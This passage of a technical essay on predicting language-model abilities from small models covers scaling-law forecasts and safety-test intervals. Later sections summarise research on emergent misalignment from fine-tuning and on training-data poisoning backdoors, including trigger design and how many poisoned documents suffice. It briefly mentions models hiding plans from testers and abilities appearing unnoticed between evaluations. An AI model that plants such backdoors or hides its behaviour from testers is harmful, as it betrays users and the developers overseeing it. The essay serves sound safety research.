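| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
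| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |

All four models have nearly the same general loss, but those trained on C4 are better at HellaSwag and those trained on the Pile are better at MMLU. A loss-based forecast therefore requires the small models and the target model to be trained on the same text. If a developer adds more mathematics or code to the larger model's training, the curve fitted to the smaller models no longer applies.

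The text used to measure the loss also matters. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another text collection, followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on computer code, C4 appeared to be much better training text.

Even a correct prediction of a larger model's task loss doesn't establish how accurate the model will be. One of the Mamba models in *LLMs on the Line* followed the loss curve closely on the ARC Challenge but never did better than guessing. To forecast accuracy, researchers also have to fit the relationship between task loss and accuracy, which requires models that score above chance.

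van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi. When they fitted every step to small models, the forecast was close to zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. They then added eleven outside models, some of them already good at GSM8K, which gave the last step a good fit. The forecasts were still poor when the fit included only the smaller Delphi models. The largest model lay near the steepest part of the accuracy curve, where a small error in its predicted loss became a large error in accuracy. Loss curves also accumulate small errors when researchers extend them far, as Lourie and colleagues warn in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments.

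Loss is therefore most useful for comparing model designs trained on the same text, or for deciding whether a small model trained for longer can stand in for a larger one. When every available model's accuracy is at the floor, loss can't by itself predict when accuracy will start to rise.

### Using small models' scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can lift a small model off the floor. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when models would succeed without it. They describe accuracy as flat until pretraining loss L falls to some value E, and as a straight rise from there:

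accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at the floor and A the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning moves E to a higher loss, which means that weaker models begin to succeed. More training examples move it further. The researchers call the relation between E and the number of examples D an emergence law:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

They fine-tune small models on different amounts of data, fit all the unknown numbers together, and then reduce D, the amount of data, to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, at 2.1 after 500 and at 2.0 after 50. If the pattern holds, the rise would start at 1.9 for a prompt with five examples, even if no model has yet reached that loss.

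They fitted the law to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from the same OpenLLaMA family. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the loss at which they predicted the rise would start was within 0.1 of the true value, which was their criterion for success.

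To see how early the method works, they removed the most capable small snapshots and refitted the law. The table shows how many times as much computation the first model with the ability used as the most capable model in the earliest successful forecast.

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computation |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

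The GSM8K figure is a little generous, because a slightly later forecast narrowly failed.

The researchers also made a forecast they couldn't check. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of the problems. The emergence law predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. In this forecast, models with 70 billion and 325 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.15. An error of 0.1 in loss, which would still count as a success, could therefore mean that scores begin to rise at more than twice or less than half the predicted size.

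The method forecasts where scores start to rise but not how high they will go. It also needs a few hundred to several thousand training examples per task, and small models that begin to succeed at the task after fine-tuning. If all the fine-tuned models fail, there is no shift in the starting point to measure. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up learning that larger models would do in pretraining. The forecast can work in either case, but not knowing which is right leaves little basis for trusting it on a new kind of task, such as one that combines many skills.

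### Hinted scaling laws

Giving the model part of the solution avoids further training. van Adrichem and colleagues turn one test into a series of easier ones by varying a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original test. They use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and H is the share shown.
- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words, equal to 1 − H.
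- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A language model gives each possible next token a numerical score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the tested model.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution, since a model could otherwise copy it.

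Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without help. More hints had roughly the same effect as more scale, so one formula could cover both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is again the logarithm of computation, or of the number of parameters for model families without a computation figure. F is the floor, A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and B is the lower limit of the S-shaped part. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in C that has the same effect as raising H by 1. After fitting the formula at every hint level, the researchers set H to 0 to forecast the larger model's score on the original test.

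Curves A and B from the start of the section show why this can work. Suppose a hint adds 6 to the sigmoid's input at every model size.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Curve A with the hint | Curve B with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 10²⁰ | 12% | 1.8% |
| 10²¹ | 50% | 50% |

A test with 1,000 questions now distinguishes the curves easily, without a model larger than 10²¹ FLOP. The comparison depends on the assumption that a tenfold increase in computation helps by the same amount with and without the hint. This held approximately in the data. A single formula with six fitted numbers missed the measured accuracies by an average of 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the kind of hint.

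Making a test easier with hints improves a forecast only if the hints leave part of the problem for the model to solve. As a control, the researchers swapped a model's answer for the correct one with probability H. Two models that score zero without this help both score exactly H with it, so the easier test can't show which is closer to success. The researchers prove that hints of this kind add nothing to a forecast.

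### How well the hinted forecasts did

The best-known result uses logit mixing on Delphi, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and the solution in the teacher's prompt. The hinted law, fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of its true 25.9%, while the standard sigmoid was off by 13 points. Across Delphi and several released model families, the median error on GSM8K, AIME and a difficult set of expert questions was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

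Random variation between runs also affected these forecasts. Delphi has three seeds at every level except the largest, which has one. Logit-mixing forecasts from nine different sets of small models missed by 3.3 points on average when they used several seeds per level, and by 10.2 points when they used only the ladder's original runs, mostly one per level. All nine forecasts concern the same ladder, so they are much weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be.

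The simpler hints worked less well alone. Even with the whole solution in the prompt, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems. When the target model used more than ten times the training computation of the largest model in the fit, forecasts from masking were substantially too low and those from truncation were too high. Averaging the two forecasts partly cancelled the errors in the researchers' data, but the errors may not have opposite signs on another task.

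Every version of the method needs a worked solution or a stronger teacher. Stronger models wrote the solutions for AIME and the expert questions. A developer whose new model will be the strongest in the world may have neither, especially for an ability that no current model has. People can write solutions to some problems, but the researchers expect suitable tests to become harder to build as models improve. A teacher for logit mixing should also tokenize text the same way as the tested models. When the researchers instead took a teacher from within each released model family, the forecasts were poor.

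The main comparison also left out cases where every model, including the largest, scored zero on the original test. The researchers considered those forecasts trivial, but such cases are among the most important for someone who wants to know whether a failure will continue, because they would show how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear. The comparison also excluded cases where every model scored above zero, so its median errors apply only to model families in which the ability appears somewhere along the series.

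Hints can also help rank models that all score near zero. For seven models with AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81%, one attempt per problem with partial solutions as hints gave about as accurate a ranking as five attempts without hints. Researchers could therefore compare small models with far fewer attempts, provided the hints preserve the models' order. The best hint level differed between tests, and the AIME ranking became much less accurate at the highest level.

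### How far ahead a null result can be trusted

A null result from an ordinary prompt is very weak evidence of how the next larger model will perform. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter snapshots scored at or very near the floor on all four tests, but the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, little more than twice the size, scored above the floor on all four.

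A null result after fine-tuning can be extrapolated further, but the four tests support extrapolating only to models with 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation. For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with a thousandth of the computation, but on tasks where the small models already had some success. Hinted laws have also made forecasts across a thousandfold increase in computation on Delphi, though for only one target model. Their typical error of about 4 percentage points is too large to confirm that an ability is absent, because a forecast of 0% would be compatible with a model that succeeds on one attempt in 25.

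These distances matter to developers who test a model for dangerous abilities as they scale it up. If a clean result holds up to h times the current computation and the developer tests again after an r-fold increase, the ability can appear unnoticed whenever r is larger than h. For example, if a clean result holds for only a 1.9-fold increase and the developer tests at every fourfold increase, a clean test at 10²² FLOP leaves the range from 1.9 × 10²² to 4 × 10²² FLOP uncovered. A hundredfold scale-up takes four tests at fourfold steps and eight at 1.9-fold steps.

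AI companies wrote intervals like these into their first safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts computation for better algorithms, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give developers warning well before a model became dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Companies revise these policies often, so these figures may no longer be in force.

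Of the three intervals, only OpenAI's doubling comes close to the shortest distance in the fine-tuning experiments. Anthropic's fourfold interval would have been short enough for MMLU but not for the other three tests, and a sixfold interval would have been too long for all four. These results show that the right interval depends on the task, and that a developer who sets one interval for every ability should base it on the least predictable ability. They can't show which interval is safe, because none of the four tests measures a dangerous ability.

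Effective compute and time limits can account for gains that raw computation does not capture. A clean result from an earlier version is out of date after a change in data, reasoning length or software tools, even if the model has had no further pretraining.

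## When findings from small models carry over

Many experiments on small models show an effect. For example, a method may help, a kind of fine-tuning may do harm, or a few attention heads may perform a task together. Even when the effect is clear in the small model, it can be absent or reversed in the target model.

### Methods that begin to help at some size

Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it does not help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The table shows the scale at which some techniques began to help in the models of the time.

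| Technique | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to write out steps, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Asking a model whether its own answer is true | Anthropic's models | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
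| Fine-tuning on instructions | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations to the examples in a prompt | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The models with 68 billion parameters are the ones that Wei and colleagues elsewhere describe as having about 100 billion.

The table includes both models that learned to write out steps by fine-tuning and models that were prompted to do so. The model sizes at which writing out steps starts to help differ by a factor of 1,700. Word problems are harder than addition, which may explain part of the gap, but no single size threshold fits both cases.

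The model size at which instruction tuning helped fell within months. Sanh and colleagues (2022) got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, which has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer, a design that usually gains more from fine-tuning. Chung and colleagues (2022) used far more training tasks and found gains in PaLM at 8 billion parameters. Human raters preferred answers from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from much larger models. This result does not directly contradict the finding that instruction tuning made small LaMDA models worse, because InstructGPT's training also used human feedback and a rater's preference is a different outcome from accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

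Smaller models can now reason step by step too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, made by training existing small models on text from its much larger R1. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model that scored 93% on grade-school maths in 2026 is much smaller than the smallest LaMDA model that benefited from chain-of-thought prompting on such problems. Neither example isolates the effect of the written steps, which would require testing the same model with and without them.

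Such a threshold therefore depends on the model's size, design and pretraining, on the fine-tuning data and method, and on the outcome measured. A group that finds no benefit at 8 billion parameters has tested only one combination of these factors. Researchers also tended to discover these methods on large models and make them work on small ones later, so a laboratory may discard some good new ideas if it tests them only on small models.

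### Moral self-correction at 22 billion and at 3.8 billion parameters

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models give less biased answers when the prompt asks them to. The models came in eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained on the same feedback data with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

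One test, BBQ, describes a situation and asks a question that the description doesn't answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined. Without further instructions, larger models gave more stereotyped answers, but the trend reversed when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer. The researchers place the start of this ability to reduce bias on request at 22 billion parameters. At 175 billion, combining the request with step-by-step reasoning cut the bias score by 84%.

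If Ganguli and colleagues had tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters, they would have seen little evidence that asking a model to avoid bias works. An earlier study of a 345-million-parameter model found that ethical advice in the prompt did not reduce bias. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that their results differ mainly because their models were larger and trained with RLHF.

The amount of RLHF affected bias even at a fixed model size. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points when the prompt stated the student's race but gave no instruction about it. With an instruction not to rely on race, the model treated both groups equally after about 600 steps of RLHF and favoured Black students after more. A comparison of model sizes at a single amount of RLHF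 training could therefore have found bias in either direction.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, later put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters. They tested two GPT-2 models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Every model from Phi-3 upwards improved when asked to avoid stereotypes, while OLMo did no better or got worse. The GPT-2 models could not answer in the required format, so their scores don't measure self-correction.

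On BBQ, Phi-3 did better than all three Llama 2 models, including the one with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues credit its safety training, which is plausible, but Phi-3 also differs from Llama 2 in its design and pretraining data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open series covered this range of sizes with the same design and training. The two studies also scored answers differently. On Winogender, where the model fills in a pronoun for a person with a given job, Liu and colleagues counted "they" as fair, whereas Ganguli and colleagues (2023) compared the model's pronouns with employment statistics. So the figures of 22 billion and 3.8 billion do not measure the same threshold.

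The capacity for moral self-correction that smaller models share may also be narrower than its name suggests. When told to answer with "they", every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards got a perfect score, but following that instruction takes no moral judgement. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively. The safest finding to carry from one size to another is that a model changes its answers on request. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning carried over less well, since it appeared on every task only at 70 billion parameters.

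### Small models built to show emergent misalignment

"Emergent" has a different meaning in "emergent misalignment", where it describes an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, whether or not it depends on model size. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and found that a minimal version was enough to produce the effect.

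Models with 3 billion parameters can show emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5, each on a different kind of advice. On questions from other domains, another language model judged 27% to 35% of their answers coherent but harmful.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. The insecure copy was significantly more misaligned with both random seeds in only two models, which had 235 and 671 billion parameters. In three others, the difference was significant with one seed. All 12 models became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead. The effect grew with model size for both kinds of data, with a correlation of 0.67 for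 code and 0.90 for medical advice.

A group with models of up to 70 billion parameters would thus have found no consistent effect of insecure code, and would have been wrong to expect the same of the largest models. The group could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the trend across smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and colleagues found that misalignment, if anything, decreased with model size between 1 and 32 billion parameters, though the result was not statistically significant.

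Size may not be the whole explanation. Both models with a consistent effect are mixture-of-experts models, so counting only active parameters might change the order of the models by size. The base version of the 671-billion-parameter model, which had only been pretrained, showed the effect with just one seed. All models trained for a single pass over 5,400 programs, and the misalignment appeared late in that pass, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. Smaller models might show it after longer training.

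The fine-tuning method can decide the outcome even when model size is fixed. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. The LoRA result also suggests that weak effects exist well below 200 billion parameters, where a comparison of average scores could easily miss them.

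An effect can also depend on less obvious features of the data, such as the length of the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice. Further training on just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to undo the damage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Repeating the original experiment on a larger model could have reproduced the same mistake, so experiments need controls even when results agree across model sizes.

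### How many poisoned documents a model needs

In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to a model's training data so that a trigger phrase sets off a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, attacks on larger models would need more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text.

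Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

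Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a continuous measure that rises as text becomes harder to predict. Attacks with 250 documents succeeded at every model size, while none with 100 did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

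This design separates the two hypotheses well. At 600 million parameters, the attack requires between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the attack at 13 billion parameters would require between about 2,200 and 5,400. It succeeded at that size with 250, so the old assumption of a fixed percentage is wrong for this backdoor. This conclusion requires no extrapolation.

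The evidence that the number stays constant is less precise. The results would also fit an increase from just over 100 documents at the smallest size to just under 250 at the largest. The number would then grow roughly as the 0.3 power of model size and, if that trend continued, reach about 900 at a trillion parameters, whereas a fixed percentage would require more than 160,000. The practical conclusion for large models is therefore much the same, provided that nothing else about the attack changes with scale.

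The researchers checked the result in other settings that took less compute. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, adding a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

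Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish, which was a good choice of outcome because even a 600-million-parameter model can produce it. Their experiment did not include backdoors that require abilities such as carrying out a malicious plan with software tools. They also don't know whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that companies give their models. Further training on clean text weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had inserted it.

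### Do circuits recur in larger models?

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts and connections that is enough to do a task. In a well-known example, a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with activity from an altered sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is enough for the task.

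Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks, including subject-verb agreement and a names task, in which the model reads a sentence that mentions two people, repeats one name, and must be completed with the other. The smallest model never learned the names task, but the models from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same procedure for it. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one.

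The procedure was more stable than the parts that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head stopped copying names during training, but the model kept its ability. That model's circuit also lacked a type of head that the larger models used, and circuits in larger models generally had more parts. A researcher can therefore expect to find a similar procedure in a larger model of this family, but has to search again for the heads that carry it out.

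Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and larger models were barely better at them. Their results are little evidence about emergent abilities, because small models lack these abilities by definition and so have no working circuit to study. The researchers think that trends may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

Later work gives further reasons for care:

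- *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, where researchers first described the names circuit, gives the right name as its top answer only 13% of the time. Reliable performance began at about 1 billion parameters in the models compared.
- Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the design of the attention layers affected circuits more than size did. In Qwen2.5, circuits for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and came to depend on a single bottleneck.
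- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 32 variants of four tasks and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another variant of the same task, in the same model.

The last result suggests a first check that takes little compute. If a circuit in the small model does not survive a change of wording, there is little reason to expect it in a larger model.

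Whether a circuit seems to grow with model size also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit's share of the model's connections fell from about 30% in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to about 3% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. This is compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that circuits in larger models have more parts, because larger models have many more connections in total.

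### Which safety questions need large models?

The argument for studying large models is that some risks may not exist in small ones. Wei and colleagues list backdoors, unintended deception and help with harmful content as risks that might emerge in future models. Misalignment from training on insecure code supports their concern, since testing only models below 200 billion parameters would have been falsely reassuring. An experiment on whether a model hides a plan from its testers requires a model that can make a plan and keep track of what the testers know. If a small model cannot do either, its honest behaviour is no evidence about how a larger one would behave.

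Backdoors were easy to study in a model with 600 million parameters. Small models allowed far more repetition than a large one would have. By the usual estimate, training all 72 models in the poisoning experiment took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than training GPT-3 once and about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. One run at GPT-4's scale could not have compared three numbers of poisoned documents or shown that the result held across seeds.

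Open access to a model's internals matters as much as cost, because it lets researchers test what causes a behavior. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of five attention heads in each misaligned model with the output of the same heads in the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this experiment on GPT-4o. The test covered only nine questions and one model size, so it identifies a cause of misalignment in these models but doesn't show that the same heads, or even similar ones, matter in a larger model.

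Remedies also need testing beyond the models in which they were found, because one that carries over to a larger model can still fail with different training data. Schreiber and Goldstein saved snapshots of their open-weight models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's service did not give them such snapshots of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment. When they trained the same open-weight models on medical advice, early stopping never avoided misalignment at that level of task performance.

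Experiments on large and small models work best in sequence. Betley and colleagues found that training a large model on insecure code made it misaligned. Later researchers found training data that produce a similar effect in small models, where they could repeat the experiment and study the model's internals. The step researchers most often skip is testing whether the cause or remedy found in a small model also applies to a large one. Small models are less suitable for estimating how common a harmful behaviour will be, because the rate depends on size, data and training method.

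### Testing whether a finding will carry over

Applying a finding from small models to a larger one requires a trend across at least three model sizes, a check of that trend at one larger size, and a reason to expect the mechanism behind it to persist.

Even testing a method at three sizes may not show whether it will help a larger model. Suppose a method improves accuracy by 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 5 points at 4 billion and 4 points at 16 billion. A straight line against the logarithm of size predicts a gain of 3 points at 64 billion. The formula for weights used earlier for planning training runs gives the errors at the three sizes weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 in this prediction, so the prediction's standard error is about 1.5 times that of each measured gain.

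| Standard error of each measured gain | 95% range at 64 billion | 95% range at 256 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −1.5 to 7.5 | −4.5 to 8.5 |
| 0.5 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | −0.2 to 4.2 |

With the larger error, the method could do harm at 64 billion parameters. Reducing the error to a third takes about nine times as many runs or questions, depending on where the error comes from. Even with the smaller error, a loss is still just possible at 256 billion. These ranges also assume that the trend stays straight, which is not a safe assumption because some inverse scaling trends turn upwards again.

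A method's gain can appear to grow or shrink with model size depending on how researchers measure it. If a method halves the number of errors at every size, it might raise accuracy from 40% to 70% in a small model, from 80% to 90% in a medium one and from 96% to 98% in a large one. The gain in accuracy falls from 30 points to 2, while the reduction in errors stays at 50%. Researchers should choose the measure that matters for the target model before looking at the trend, and report both.

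The check at a larger size is most useful where competing explanations predict different results. In the poisoning experiment, the two explanations were that an attack needs a fixed percentage of poisoned documents or a fixed number of them. These predicted similar requirements for models of nearly equal size but very different ones at 13 billion parameters. The comparison between pre-norm and post-norm designs did not check whether the curves cross beyond the largest size tested, which was its main uncertainty. The check can be much smaller than the original experiment. A group that has tested ten versions of a method on small models can run only the best version and the baseline on the larger model, with the same controls and more than one seed.

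Researchers have reason to expect the mechanism to persist only if they can identify something that the small models and the target model share. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model learns a backdoor through a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned text. When they put many poisoned examples into each update, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total, as this explanation predicts. A larger model trained in the same way can receive the same number of such updates, which gives some reason to expect the attack to work on it too. The explanation does not cover later safety training, which the small models never had.

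There is a weaker basis for extrapolating results on misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This misalignment is more common in the largest models tested, but nobody has shown whether that is due to their size, design or starting alignment. A group that can only afford to study it in small models should limit its conclusion to the sizes and training method it tested. The group can still predict the result at the next size, so that someone with access to a larger model can check.
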